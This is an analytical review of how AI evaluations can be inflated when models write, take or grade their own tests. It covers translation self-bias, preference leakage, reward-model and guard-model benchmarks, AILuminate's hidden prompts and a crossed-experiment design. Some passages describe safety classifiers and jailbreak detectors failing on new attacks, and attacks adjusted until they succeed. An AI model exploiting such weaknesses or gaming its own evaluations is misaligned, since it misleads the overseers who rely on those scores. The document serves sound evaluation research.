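In the Claude experiments, models from one company wrote the training data, took the test and did much of the grading. A model may score better on a test because it, or a closely related model, wrote or graded that test. The clearest measurements of this effect come from machine translation. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 write translation tests, take one another's tests and grade the results.

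### Self-bias as a difference in rank

Each model wrote 200 texts in each of four languages: Aymara, Bemba, Kurdish and Luo. The prompts varied the topic, length and style to keep the texts diverse. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written the text graded each translation from 1 to 6. The researchers then turned the grades for each text into ranks, where 1 is best. These are the average ranks:

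| Translator | Gemini's benchmark | GPT-4.1's benchmark | Claude's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Every model came first on its own benchmark. Xu and colleagues define self-bias as

self-bias = rank on its own benchmark − average rank on the other models' benchmarks

Claude's self-bias is 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782)/2 = −0.550. A negative value means that the model's own benchmark ranks it higher than the other models' benchmarks do. Gemini's self-bias is −0.261 and GPT-4.1's is −0.294. Half a rank is a lot here because translations often tied. Without ties, the ranks in each column would add up to 6, but they add up to between 4.1 and 4.5.

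The measure somewhat exaggerates each model's bias. Claude ranks low on Gemini's benchmark partly because it favors Gemini, which makes Claude's own self-bias look larger. One way to avoid this is to ignore each model's result on the benchmark it wrote, which leaves one comparison per benchmark. GPT-4.1 narrowly beat Claude on Gemini's benchmark, Gemini beat Claude on GPT-4.1's, and Gemini beat GPT-4.1 on Claude's. All three results fit the order Gemini, GPT-4.1, Claude, so Claude's benchmark probably ranked the weakest translator first. Human ratings of the translations would settle this, but the study has none.

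Generated benchmarks were more reliable for models that had not written them. On Bemba texts, all three models ranked open models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba in the same order.

### Writing the test and grading it

To separate the two roles, the researchers used MetricX-QE, an independent automatic measure of translation quality, to grade the translations of the models' texts. They also had the models grade translations of human-written texts. The table shows average self-bias for translation into English.

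| The model's role | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the test | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Grades translations of human-written texts | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Writes and grades | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Writing the test gave Claude only a small advantage (−0.093), which grew to −0.550 when Claude also graded the translations. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, since doing both produced more bias than writing alone for all three models. For Gemini and GPT-4.1, however, grading human-written texts produced more bias than doing both. The comparison isn't clean because the tests contained different texts, but it means the claim of compounding is well supported only for Claude.

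A model can also gain an advantage by avoiding text it translates badly. The texts were easier to translate when the models also wrote a reference translation for each one. Gemini's error score on Bemba fell from 8.49 to 2.73, although Claude's fell only from 4.07 to 3.89. The bias remained when the models wrote only the texts. On Bemba, it was −0.515 for Gemini, −0.253 for GPT-4.1 and −0.763 for Claude.

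### Repetition in low-resource languages

Xu and colleagues argue that when a model writes in a low-resource language, one with little text available for training, it reuses a few familiar patterns, which it then handles better than other models do. They measured this reuse with chrF, a score based on short sequences of characters that two texts share. For each text, they averaged its five highest scores against the same model's other texts, then its five highest against each other model's texts.

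GPT-4.1's Bemba texts averaged 37.8 against its own texts on other topics, and 32.3 and 31.6 against the other two models' texts. The gap was smaller in English, where its texts averaged 34.9 against its own and 33.0 and 31.5 against the other models'.

In Aymara and Bemba, 22.3% of Gemini's texts repeated the same phrase over and over, compared with 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. One of Gemini's texts about cell phones repeated a single Aymara word dozens of times, and Gemini translated it into a sensible sentence about "various other activities". But Gemini kept the repetition in about 90% of its translations of its own repetitive Aymara texts, compared with 94% for each of the other two models.

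If repetition causes the bias, choosing more varied texts should reduce it. From each set of 200 texts, the researchers selected the 50 that least resembled the model's other texts and compared them with a random 50.

| Who graded | Texts | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-QE | Random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| MetricX-QE | Most varied | −0.170 | −0.195 | +0.045 |
| The model that wrote the test | Random | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 |
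| The model that wrote the test | Most varied | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

For all three models, filtering reduced the bias from writing the test. It had little effect for GPT-4.1 and Claude when they also graded, which makes sense because filtering the texts doesn't change the judge.

The bias nearly disappeared when the models wrote in English and translated into Aymara or Bemba, with every model's self-bias between −0.15 and +0.15. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the models' English texts. But the bias from grading alone differed between translation directions in the same way (−0.30 to −0.44 into English, −0.11 to +0.10 out of it), and people had written the texts in that condition, so something else must contribute. The models may have more recognizable habits when they translate into English, or they may grade Bemba too poorly to favor any model consistently.

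The researchers repeated the experiment with open-ended chat prompts. In Bemba, self-bias was −0.385 for Gemini, −0.218 for GPT-4.1 and −0.180 for Claude. In English, the language of most safety benchmarks, it was close to zero for Gemini and Claude but still −0.205 for GPT-4.1. An English safety benchmark might therefore favor the model that wrote it only slightly, or not at all, depending on the model.

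### Judges related to the training data

A judge can also favor a model trained on text from the judge or a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a small base model, called a "student," on each set of answers. The three generators then judged the students' responses in pairs.

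For each student, the researchers calculated how far its win rate with the related judge exceeded its average win rate with both judges:

leakage = (win rate with related judge − average win rate) / average win rate

They averaged this over the two students in a pair. If each student wins 60% of comparisons with its related judge and 40% with the other, each student's average is 50% and the leakage is 20%. The table gives the results for Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

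| How the judge is related to the generator | Leakage |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The generator learned from the judge's text | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but a different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 | 2.8% |

For evenly matched students, 8.9% means that each wins about 54% of comparisons with its related judge and 46% with the other. Weaker family resemblance may not fully explain the drop to 2.8%, because the judges from other series were also older and less capable.

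Leakage did not occur with every pair of generators. With GPT-4o and Llama, it was −0.1% for Mistral students and 1.7% for Qwen students. Leakage also depended on the training method. It was only 5.2% when the generators ranked pairs of responses for training instead of writing responses for the students to imitate.

Style accounts for some of the effect. In a later version of the experiment, another model rewrote the students' responses to neutralize their style while keeping the content, and leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Neutralizing the formatting had a similar effect. The study had no placebo rewrite, so part of the drop may come from having any third model rewrite the text. In a separate test against human judgments, paraphrasing did not reduce the judge's bias.

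### From chat judges to safety judges

Suppose a developer has GPT-4o write careful answers to risky requests, fine-tunes a chat model on them, and uses GPT-4o to judge whether the new model's responses are safe. The chat model learns GPT-4o's way of declining, including its warnings and tone. If the judge is more lenient toward borderline responses in that style, the safety score rises more than actual safety does. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes a similar conflict of interest when a model judges safety-filtered versions of itself.

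Safety judges usually decide whether a single response is harmful, whereas Li and colleagues measured which of two responses a judge preferred. They also found less leakage on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, than on subjective ones. The effect on safety scores could therefore be smaller than their figures suggest, especially for clear-cut requests.

Direct evidence from safety judging is mixed. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, tested judges on responses to jailbreak attempts that human experts had labeled. Four models that judged their own responses missed unsafe ones at a rate at least 11.4% higher than a panel of all four that debated each case. But a panel may simply be a better judge. The paper's accuracy figures also allow a comparison with the other three models judging alone:

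| Model that wrote the responses | Accuracy when it judged itself (%) | Average accuracy of the other three (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.0 | 82.8 |
| Grok 3 | 84.5 | 88.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.5 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 84.8 |

Models do not seem to have a general advantage on their own responses. GPT-5 and Grok 3 did worse than the other models on theirs, while Llama and DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better.

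*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong tendency for judges to favor models from their own family, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a mental-health test, also reports no sign of favoritism, but its evidence is weaker. Its two judges, from OpenAI and Google, agreed on about 60% of responses from GPT-3.5 and 62% of those from Gemini 2.5. These similar rates don't rule out favoritism, because if each judge were lenient toward its own family, they would disagree about both families' responses.

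A judge may clearly prefer outputs from its own model family because they are better. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that comparing a judge's scores for its own and other models' outputs can wrongly suggest bias if the other outputs are worse. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also treats differences in quality as a source of error in such comparisons.

### Wrong labels matter more than style

A model can have an advantage on a test it wrote even when the answers are fixed and no judge is involved. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write questions and answers for tests of mathematics and language understanding. To adjust for difficulty, they divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models. Self-bias is this relative score on the model's own test minus its relative score on a human-written benchmark. It averaged 0.103 in mathematics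 and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models average 60% on both tests, a self-bias of 0.103 equals about 6 percentage points.

The researchers then estimated three sources of the bias. To estimate the effect of style, they had each model reword human-written questions but kept the human answers. For subject matter, they had another model reword and answer the questions that the first model had written. For wrong labels, they had each model supply the answers to human-written questions.

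| Source of self-bias | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Subject matter | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong labels | 0.092 | 0.055 |

Wrong labels mattered most because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If it gives a wrong answer when writing the test and the same answer when taking it, the test counts that answer as correct. In a safety test, a model could mistakenly label a dangerous request harmless and then get credit for answering it. Human labels, as in WildGuardTest, largely prevent this.

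Some models did worse on generated tests than on human-written ones. A distilled DeepSeek model, for example, had lower relative scores in both subjects on the tests that most of the models wrote. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to contamination of the human-written benchmarks. A statistical check found signs of contamination for two models in mathematics and four in language understanding, including the DeepSeek model in both. These models' scores on the human-written benchmarks were probably too high, which made their results on new tests look low by comparison. Contamination can also hide inflated scores on generated tests when human-written benchmarks are the baseline.

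Combining tests from several models removed most of the bias. In the full method, the models also exchange topics, reword one another's questions and check one another's answers. The method gives less weight to tests whose results differ from the combined results. Across three subjects and two ways of generating tests, it cut average self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009. Rewording alone had little effect, lowering the bias from 0.121 to 0.107 in mathematics and leaving it unchanged in commonsense reasoning.

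### Harder tests that still favor their author

*NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that how many failures generated safety tests find depends on how the prompts are made, although one might expect few if a model writes easy tests for itself. Its system divides a subject such as self-harm into increasingly narrow topics. It then searches for published research on each topic, identifies the groups of people affected, and has a language model write questions from their point of view. The table shows how often, in percent, four unnamed models failed on these prompts, on human-written prompts, and on prompts from a simple request to a language model.

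| Subject | Model | Human-written | Simple generated | NodeSyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | A | 20.3 | 9.0 | 26.7 |
| Medical advice | B | 31.8 | 5.1 | 32.3 |
| Medical advice | C | 17.5 | 6.9 | 31.3 |
| Medical advice | D | 24.9 | 5.1 | 28.8 |
| Self-harm | A | 15.9 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| Self-harm | B | 8.9 | 2.0 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | C | 1.9 | 2.3 | 9.9 |
| Self-harm | D | 4.8 | 2.0 | 14.6 |

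The paper's headline figure, up to five times as many failures as on human-written prompts, comes from Model C on self-harm. In medical advice, failure rates on NodeSyn's prompts were 1.02 to 1.8 times those on human-written prompts. The simple generated prompts were easier than the human-written ones in seven of the eight comparisons.

Some recorded failures may not have been dangerous. A medical response failed if it gave information without a disclaimer, and many of NodeSyn's failures involved questions about malpractice liability, where a disclaimer may matter less. A response about self-harm generally had to include specific sources of help to count as safe, even if the question came from a researcher. One language model graded all the responses, and human reviewers found errors in 8.6% of a sample of 700 cases.

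A test's difficulty also doesn't show which model it favors. Suppose models A and B each fail 5% of a human-written safety test. Model A then writes a harder test, on which it fails 15% of the prompts and B fails 25%. Both models now look less safe, but A looks safer than B even though they tied on the human-written test. In the translation study, for example, the Bemba texts that Gemini wrote without references had the worst translation scores of the three models' texts, yet Gemini's benchmark still favored Gemini by half a rank.

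A safety test could also favor the model that wrote it by omitting the requests that model is most likely to answer. A model asked to write dangerous requests can only write ones that it recognizes as dangerous and does not refuse to produce, so the test would lack requests whose danger the model fails to detect. This is a hypothesis, and the test could instead put the model at a disadvantage, since a model might be more likely to comply with requests in its own style.

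NodeSyn's results can't show whether a benchmark favors the model that wrote it, because Rashid and colleagues do not name the generator, the judge or the tested models. On self-harm, the four models ranked in the same order on human-written and NodeSyn prompts. On medical advice, Model C had the lowest failure rate on the human-written prompts but the third lowest on NodeSyn's. The generator's influence could cause such a change, but so could a difference in topics between the two sets of prompts.

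### No direct test in safety

The self-bias results come from translation, chat, and questions with fixed answers. No published study appears to have had several models each write a safety test and then compared each model's score on its own test with its scores on the others'.

In the closest safety experiment, *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested 13 open models on every combination of prompts and grading methods from five safety benchmarks. Changing the grading method typically shifted a model's measured rate of unsafe responses more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 0.155 compared with 0.099). On one benchmark's prompts, its own grading method classified 97% of responses as unsafe, while the other four classified between about 12% and 45% as unsafe.

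These results fit the translation study's finding that grading matters more than writing the test, though the difference held for only 8 of the 13 models. They do not show favoritism, because each grading method combined a judge model with its own instructions and threshold. Khan and Hadfield-Menell used a Llama model as one judge and tested several Llama models, so their data might allow a first check of whether that judge is more lenient toward its own family. The data would not allow a check of whether a model does better on safety prompts it wrote itself.

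## Scores on newly written test prompts

Khan and Hadfield-Menell recombined the prompts and grading methods of existing safety tests. Other researchers have replaced the prompts and compared the new scores with the old ones. If a system did well because it had memorized the old prompts, or because its training text resembled them, its score should fall. But a score can also fall because the new test has harder prompts, a different format, or a different share of harmful items.

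### From RewardBench to RewardBench 2

Developers often train a chat model with the help of a reward model, which gives each response a number meant to reflect its quality. The reward model learns from pairs of responses in which a person or another model has picked the better one. If it gives responses A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the probability that A is better is

P(A is better) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

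The chat model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives high scores for a style rather than for quality, the chat model will learn that style.

RewardBench, the first widely used test of reward models, pairs a good response with a bad one and takes its prompts and responses from existing tests. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor with 1,865 prompts. About 70% of these are unreleased messages that people had sent to a chatbot, which the WildChat project collected with their consent. Models score about 20 points lower on the new test than on RewardBench.

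Much of this drop comes from changes other than the new prompts. In most of RewardBench 2, a model has to pick one good response out of four, so guessing is right 25% of the time instead of 50%. A model that prefers the good response in 94.3% of single comparisons would prefer it to all three bad responses only 83.9% of the time if the comparisons were independent (0.943³). The new test also adds three subjects: factual accuracy, precise instructions such as avoiding the letter "u", and questions with several correct answers. The other three subjects (mathematics, safety and staying on topic) are new versions of subjects in earlier tests.

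The table separates these changes for three reward models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports their scores on the original RewardBench. All figures are percentages.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Expected with four responses | RewardBench 2, revised subjects | RewardBench 2, added subjects | RewardBench 2, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 83.9 | 85.3 | 65.3 | 75.3 |
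| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 86.0 | 85.5 | 67.4 | 76.5 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 95.0 | 85.7 | 82.7 | 62.3 | 72.5 |

On the revised subjects, all three models scored within about 3 points of the score predicted from the change in format alone. The rest of the drop comes mainly from the added subjects, especially precise instructions, where these models scored between 35% and 42%. The prediction is rough, partly because the two tests weight their subjects differently. Errors also tend to cluster on difficult prompts, which would raise the expected score and mean that the new prompts account for more of the drop.

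Changes in ranking are more informative, because every model faces the same change in format. In Liu and colleagues' results, the reward model InternLM2-20B beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on RewardBench (90.2 to 84.2) but lost to it on RewardBench 2 (56.3 to 64.7). Developers may have tuned specialized reward models to the older test, or a general model like Claude may be better at the subjects added in RewardBench 2.

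Malik and colleagues suspect such tuning too. The correlation between scores on the two tests was 0.97 among 17 reward models they trained, but lower among other developers' models. Some of the 17 were deliberately bad, which widened the range of scores and raised the correlation. But Liu and colleagues also found, among 31 open reward models, that gains on RewardBench from about 80 to above 90 did not consistently carry over to newer tests. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data.

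### What the safety subset measures

The 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list scored between 88.1% and 96.9% on the safety subset. None of them could have lost more than 12 points, even from a perfect score on the old safety section, so the 20-point drop does not apply to safety.

The safety subset's 450 prompts come from CoCoNot, an earlier dataset about when a chat model should not comply, so the subset isn't a test of new human-written prompts either. The paper does not state who first wrote the prompts. Twelve language models wrote the responses. Most recent models declined correctly, so the researchers included a model with deliberately weak safeguards and used simple jailbreaks to get more harmful answers. GPT-4o graded the responses against written criteria, and the researchers checked every item by hand.

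Each item has one response that declines and three that comply. Declining is therefore always correct, so a reward model could score well by favoring the familiar wording of a refusal. Even a model that favored refusing every harmless question would lose no points on these items. The criteria accept partial refusals, though, so the correct responses are not all alike. A baseline that scores responses without the prompts, like the hypothesis-only classifiers used on natural language inference data, would show how well this shortcut works, but Malik and colleagues do not report one.

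Models still write responses to new prompts in their own style. In a separate experiment with 977 prompts, Malik and colleagues found that reward models ranked text from their own base model, or a closely related model, slightly higher than other reward models did. To limit this bias, they included responses from many models in the benchmark.

### GPT-4 as the source of the labels

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, raise a different objection to the original RewardBench. GPT-4 labeled the better response for some prompts in the Chat-Hard section, which they argue favors reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. They also point out that correct mathematics answers appeared in a box while wrong ones followed the heading "# Answer", so formatting alone could reveal which answer was correct. The GPT-4 objection doesn't concern the safety section, and they don't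 estimate how much GPT-4's labeling raised scores.

RewardBench 2 allows a partial check, because GPT-4o helped label both its factual accuracy and safety subsets. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from five small base models on two preference datasets: Tulu, which GPT-4o labeled, and Skywork, which combined several existing datasets. On average across the five base models, the reward models trained on Tulu scored 10.9 points higher on factual accuracy than those trained on Skywork, but 6.8 points lower on safety.

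A general advantage from sharing a labeler should have appeared on both subsets. But Tulu is more than three times as large as Skywork, and Skywork includes data from WildGuard, which would help with safety, so the result doesn't rule out a smaller advantage from GPT-4o's labels.

### Ten guard models and 145 new prompts

Richard Young's *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* reports the large drop in Qwen3Guard's accuracy mentioned earlier. Young tested ten guard models once on each of 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy was 57.2 points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones, while the accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was only 6.5 points lower.

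These accuracies are hard to compare because the two sets contain different shares of harmful prompts. About 62% of the public prompts are harmful (800 of 1,300), compared with 93% of the new ones (135 of 145). A guard model that lets nearly everything through gets the safe prompts right, so its accuracy falls when a smaller share of the test is safe, even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts.

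We can estimate from Young's totals how many harmful prompts each guard model caught in each set. The last column gives ranges because the paper doesn't report separate results for the ten safe prompts in the new set. The paper also omits the tenth guard model from its comparison of public and new prompts.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public (%) | Accuracy, new (%) | Harmful prompts caught, public (%) | Harmful prompts caught, new (%) |
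|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 90 | 29–36 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 84 | 37–44 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 82 | 43–50 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2 | 27.6 | 48 | 22–30 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8 | 24.1 | 49 | 19–26 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9 | 51.0 | 59 | 47–55 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5 | 29.7 | 33 | 24–32 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 50 | 46–53 |
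| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 22 | 19–27 |

Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but at most 36% of the new ones, so its drop is not due to the different mix of prompts. LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell 26 points, but it caught roughly the same share of harmful prompts in both sets.

The mix can also explain the whole 6.5-point drop for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which caught about half of the harmful prompts in each set. The drop is also smaller than the 8.2-point margin of error Young gives for the new prompts. The model caught more of the new harmful prompts than most of the other models, but it was right on only 65.7% of safe prompts, although Young presents it as the best at handling unfamiliar attacks. Many of its errors were apparently answers without a usable verdict, since it explicitly allowed only 12.5% of harmful prompts. In 11.1% of cases, it answered the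 prompt like a chat assistant instead of classifying it.

### Possible causes of Qwen3Guard's drop

Young suggests that the public prompts may have been in the guard models' training data. This is plausible because many are jailbreaks that users shared in 2022 and 2023, so developers had plenty of time to collect them. But Young did not search any training data and acknowledges that the results cannot prove contamination.

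The new prompts may also be harder. Young reports that the study's authors wrote them, and warns that this may have favored attacks they expected to succeed. Ten were deliberately borderline cases, where the correct label depends on the policy. Annotators agreed closely on the labels (a kappa of 0.89), so careless labeling is unlikely to explain such a large drop. But a guard model's developer may have used a different policy for the borderline cases.

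The three guard models that did best on public prompts all scored much lower on the new ones. The new prompts may be harder, which would lower every capable model's score. Difficulty doesn't as easily explain why Qwen3Guard fell so much further than Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B, which had similar results on public prompts but was 13 points more accurate on the new ones. Qwen3Guard may have been tuned more closely to public attacks, or it may use a narrower definition of harm.

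A match between two generators' styles is unlikely to be the main cause, because people wrote at least half of the harmful public prompts. A guard model could still have learned the typical length and layout of those jailbreaks. That would be a match with human-written text, like the one between WildGuard's real conversations and ToxicChat. The new set might also have a generator's style, since Young does not say whether a language model helped write it.

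Young did rule out one other explanation for Qwen3Guard's drop, an unlucky choice of the instructions that accompany each prompt. Across seven versions of those instructions, Qwen3Guard's overall accuracy varied by only 1.0 point, while ShieldGemma-2B's varied by 20.7 points.

The small size of the new set matters less for Qwen3Guard than for the other models, because Qwen3Guard's score dropped by about seven times the margin of error. However, that margin is calculated for a random sample of attacks. Young's prompts came in groups of similar attacks, one with 47 prompts, so they provide less independent evidence than 145 unrelated prompts would. The new set also has only ten safe prompts, which is too few to show how often a guard model raises false alarms, and a model that flagged every prompt would score 93%.

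### A perfect score that fell to zero

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026), a study of small detectors for prompt injections and jailbreaks, reports an even larger drop. A detector from the security company ProtectAI had an F1 of 1.0 on 50 items that a language model had written, but an F1 of 0 on 200 prompts from JBB-Behaviors, part of the public benchmark JailbreakBench. Neves and colleagues treat this as evidence that the detector had memorized known attacks.

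The two tests measure different things. ProtectAI released its model to detect prompt injections. JBB-Behaviors contains plain requests, half harmful and half harmless, with no injected instructions, so the model may be working as intended when it lets a harmful request through.

The detector flagged almost nothing on JBB-Behaviors, harmful or not, with a false positive rate of 1%, as would be expected if it found no injections. Its AUC was 0.600, so its scores only slightly separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. Memorization could also produce these results, and Neves and colleagues did not test for it separately, for example with new prompt injections.

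The F1 of 0 also depends on the threshold. Neves and colleagues describe it as the maximum over a range of thresholds, but flagging all 200 prompts would give an F1 of 0.67. Evidently, either their range did not extend low enough or they used a fixed threshold for this detector.

GuardNet's own F1 on JBB-Behaviors was 0.714, only slightly better than flagging everything, and it wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless prompts. Its AUC fell from 0.947 on the model-written items to 0.747. The choice of threshold can't explain that drop, because AUC doesn't depend on it, but the move from attacks to plain requests could. Llama 3.1 8B, a general chat model that Neves and colleagues prompted to do the same job, reached 0.864 on JBB-Behaviors, so the harmful requests there are not especially hard to recognize.

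### Hidden prompts in AILuminate

Keeping test prompts secret prevents developers from training on them. The industry consortium MLCommons runs the largest safety benchmark of this kind, AILuminate, which grades chat systems in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm and privacy. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes 24,000 English prompts, half for practice and half hidden for official grading.

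MLCommons drew the practice and hidden halves at random from the same pool, so both reflect the same suppliers' writing habits. A developer who trains a chat model on good responses to the practice prompts could therefore improve its official grade without seeing any hidden prompts. WildGuardTest has the same limitation. MLCommons also holds reserve prompts that it can swap into the official test to check for overfitting. These would help detect memorization of the hidden prompts but would miss a stylistic match if they came from the same suppliers.

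It is also unclear how many of the prompts people wrote. Ghosh and colleagues call them "human-created", but the three contracted suppliers who provided them could make variants from a template and had to record whether a language model had generated or translated any part of each prompt. The paper does not give the share that a model helped write. None of the prompts come from real users' conversations, although 15 volunteers each checked 30 to 50 of them for realism.

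A group of language models judges the responses, and the grade depends on a comparison with a reference system:

relative score = system's share of violating responses / reference system's share

The reference is the worse of the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. If 2% of the reference's responses break the rules, a system earns "Very Good" when at most 1% of its own do, "Good" when between 1% and 3% do, and "Poor" when 6% or more do. "Excellent" requires 0.1% or less regardless of the reference's rate. If familiar wording helped every system equally, its effect would largely cancel out in the relative score, but a system tuned to the practice prompts would still gain an advantage.

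Several frontier models have earned "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. MLCommons reports that all 39 models it tested did worse when it added jailbreak techniques to the prompts. In the text-only results in its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, three unnamed systems earned "Very Good" and none earned "Excellent". Because jailbreaks make the test harder, these drops are weak evidence of how familiar the original prompts were to the models.

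Even the jailbreak results may understate what a determined attacker can do, because an attacker can adjust prompts to the target. In a preliminary study for AILuminate, the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its attacks from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of adjustment.

Hidden prompts can leak during testing because an evaluator normally has to send them to the developer's servers. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot that avoids this. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the model runs on the prompts inside a secure computing environment where Google cannot read the prompts and the evaluator cannot copy the model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the prompts as unreleased sets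 from MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Neither announcement gives the model's scores.

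## Designing a test that separates style from capability

A crossed experiment can show whether style inflated a score, because it changes who wrote the training data and who wrote the test while keeping the content of the test requests the same. Hidden or newly written prompts can show that the score was too high, but not whether style was the reason.

### Two guard models, three versions of each request

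To find out what a guard model gains from synthetic data written by generator A, a developer can train two copies of the same base model on the same existing data and add A's data to only one. Both copies then classify the same requests in three versions, one written by A, one by an unrelated generator B and one by people. Each request, harmful or harmless, keeps the same aim and details in every version. For example, the three versions of a request for help hiding stolen goods differ only in wording.

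The developer should choose each copy's threshold for flagging requests on separate data before the test. Otherwise the extra training might make one copy flag more requests, both safe and unsafe, and its accuracy would rise or fall depending on the share of unsafe requests in the test.

Generator B should come from a different company than A, and someone who has not seen A's instructions should write B's. If the two models are closely related, part of the gain that is specific to A will also appear on B. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much this can matter. A detector trained on the output of one small Qwen model reached an AUC of 0.95 on another Qwen model, while one trained on DistilGPT2 reached 0.82 on Gemma. An unrelated B can be hard to find. For example, 74 open models wrote training pairs for *SingGuard-NSFA*,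 and few open models are unrelated to all of them.

### A worked example with invented scores

The scores in this table are invented. They give the percentage of requests that each copy classifies correctly.

| Training data | Requests written by A | Requests written by B | Requests written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without A's data | 80 | 80 | 78 |
| With A's data | 92 | 86 | 81 |
| Gain | 12 | 6 | 3 |

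The 12-point gain on A's text splits into three parts:

- specific to A = gain on A − gain on B = 12 − 6 = 6 points
- shared by model-written text = gain on B − gain on human text = 6 − 3 = 3 points
- carried over to human text = 3 points

If the guard model is meant for text that people write, A's version inflates the gain by 9 points. A developer who tested only on B's version would report a gain of 6 points, twice the 3-point gain on human text.

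The starting scores are close, so differences in room for improvement don't explain the result. Training on A's data removed 60% of the errors on A's version (from 20 to 8), 30% on B's and 14% on the human version, the same order as the raw gains.

The middle part is the hardest to interpret. It could come from a style common to language models, or from clearer cues in B's text that any extra training would help a classifier use. The inference experiments mostly supported the second explanation. Training a third copy of the guard model on an equal amount of new human-written data would help distinguish the two. If this copy also gained more on B's version than on the human version, B's text would probably be easier to classify. The third copy would also show whether A's data is any better than the same amount of human-written data.

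### Keeping the requests equal

The subtraction works only if the three versions have the same content, difficulty and labeling rules. If A's version were mostly about drugs and the human version mostly about fraud, a larger gain on A's version might mean only that A's training data covers drugs well. If the human version had more borderline requests, the gain there might be smaller because borderline requests are harder. And if A's labels followed a stricter policy than the human labels, a model that had learned A's policy and applied it correctly would lose points on the human version.

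Rashid and colleagues found a difference between test sets that can't be attributed to style. One guard model passed 13.69% of human-written self-harm queries as safe, compared with 56.35% of NodeSyn's. The human-written queries came from a dataset about suicidal posts on social media, whereas some of NodeSyn's represented researchers or healthcare professionals, and some of those may really be safe.

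Giving every writer the same brief does not isolate style, because the content can change along with it. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026) compared students' role-played bullying chats with chats that three language models wrote from a set of scenarios. GPT-4o toned down the harmful content, and Grok 2 exaggerated the aggression. Llama 3.3 came closest to the students' chats overall but blurred the differences between bullies, victims and bystanders.

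Reviewers should check the finished versions of each request without knowing who or what wrote them. They label each version under a single policy and rate how openly it states its aim. If the labels or ratings differ between versions, the researcher revises the versions or drops the request from all three sets. Some judgment is unavoidable, because generators tend to be explicit and explicitness is partly a matter of style. One workable rule is to fix the facts and aims that a request must contain and leave the wording, order, length and tone to the writer.

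Starting with requests that people wrote is safer than having a model rewrite generated prompts to sound human, although the rewriting saves money. *PersonaFactory* (2026) tried something similar to the rewriting approach, putting user messages into the styles of many synthetic personas. A trained classifier could still tell the results from real users' messages, and each addition of style information moved the text further from the original. In the safer design, the researcher reduces each human-written request to a list of facts and has A and B write new versions from the list.

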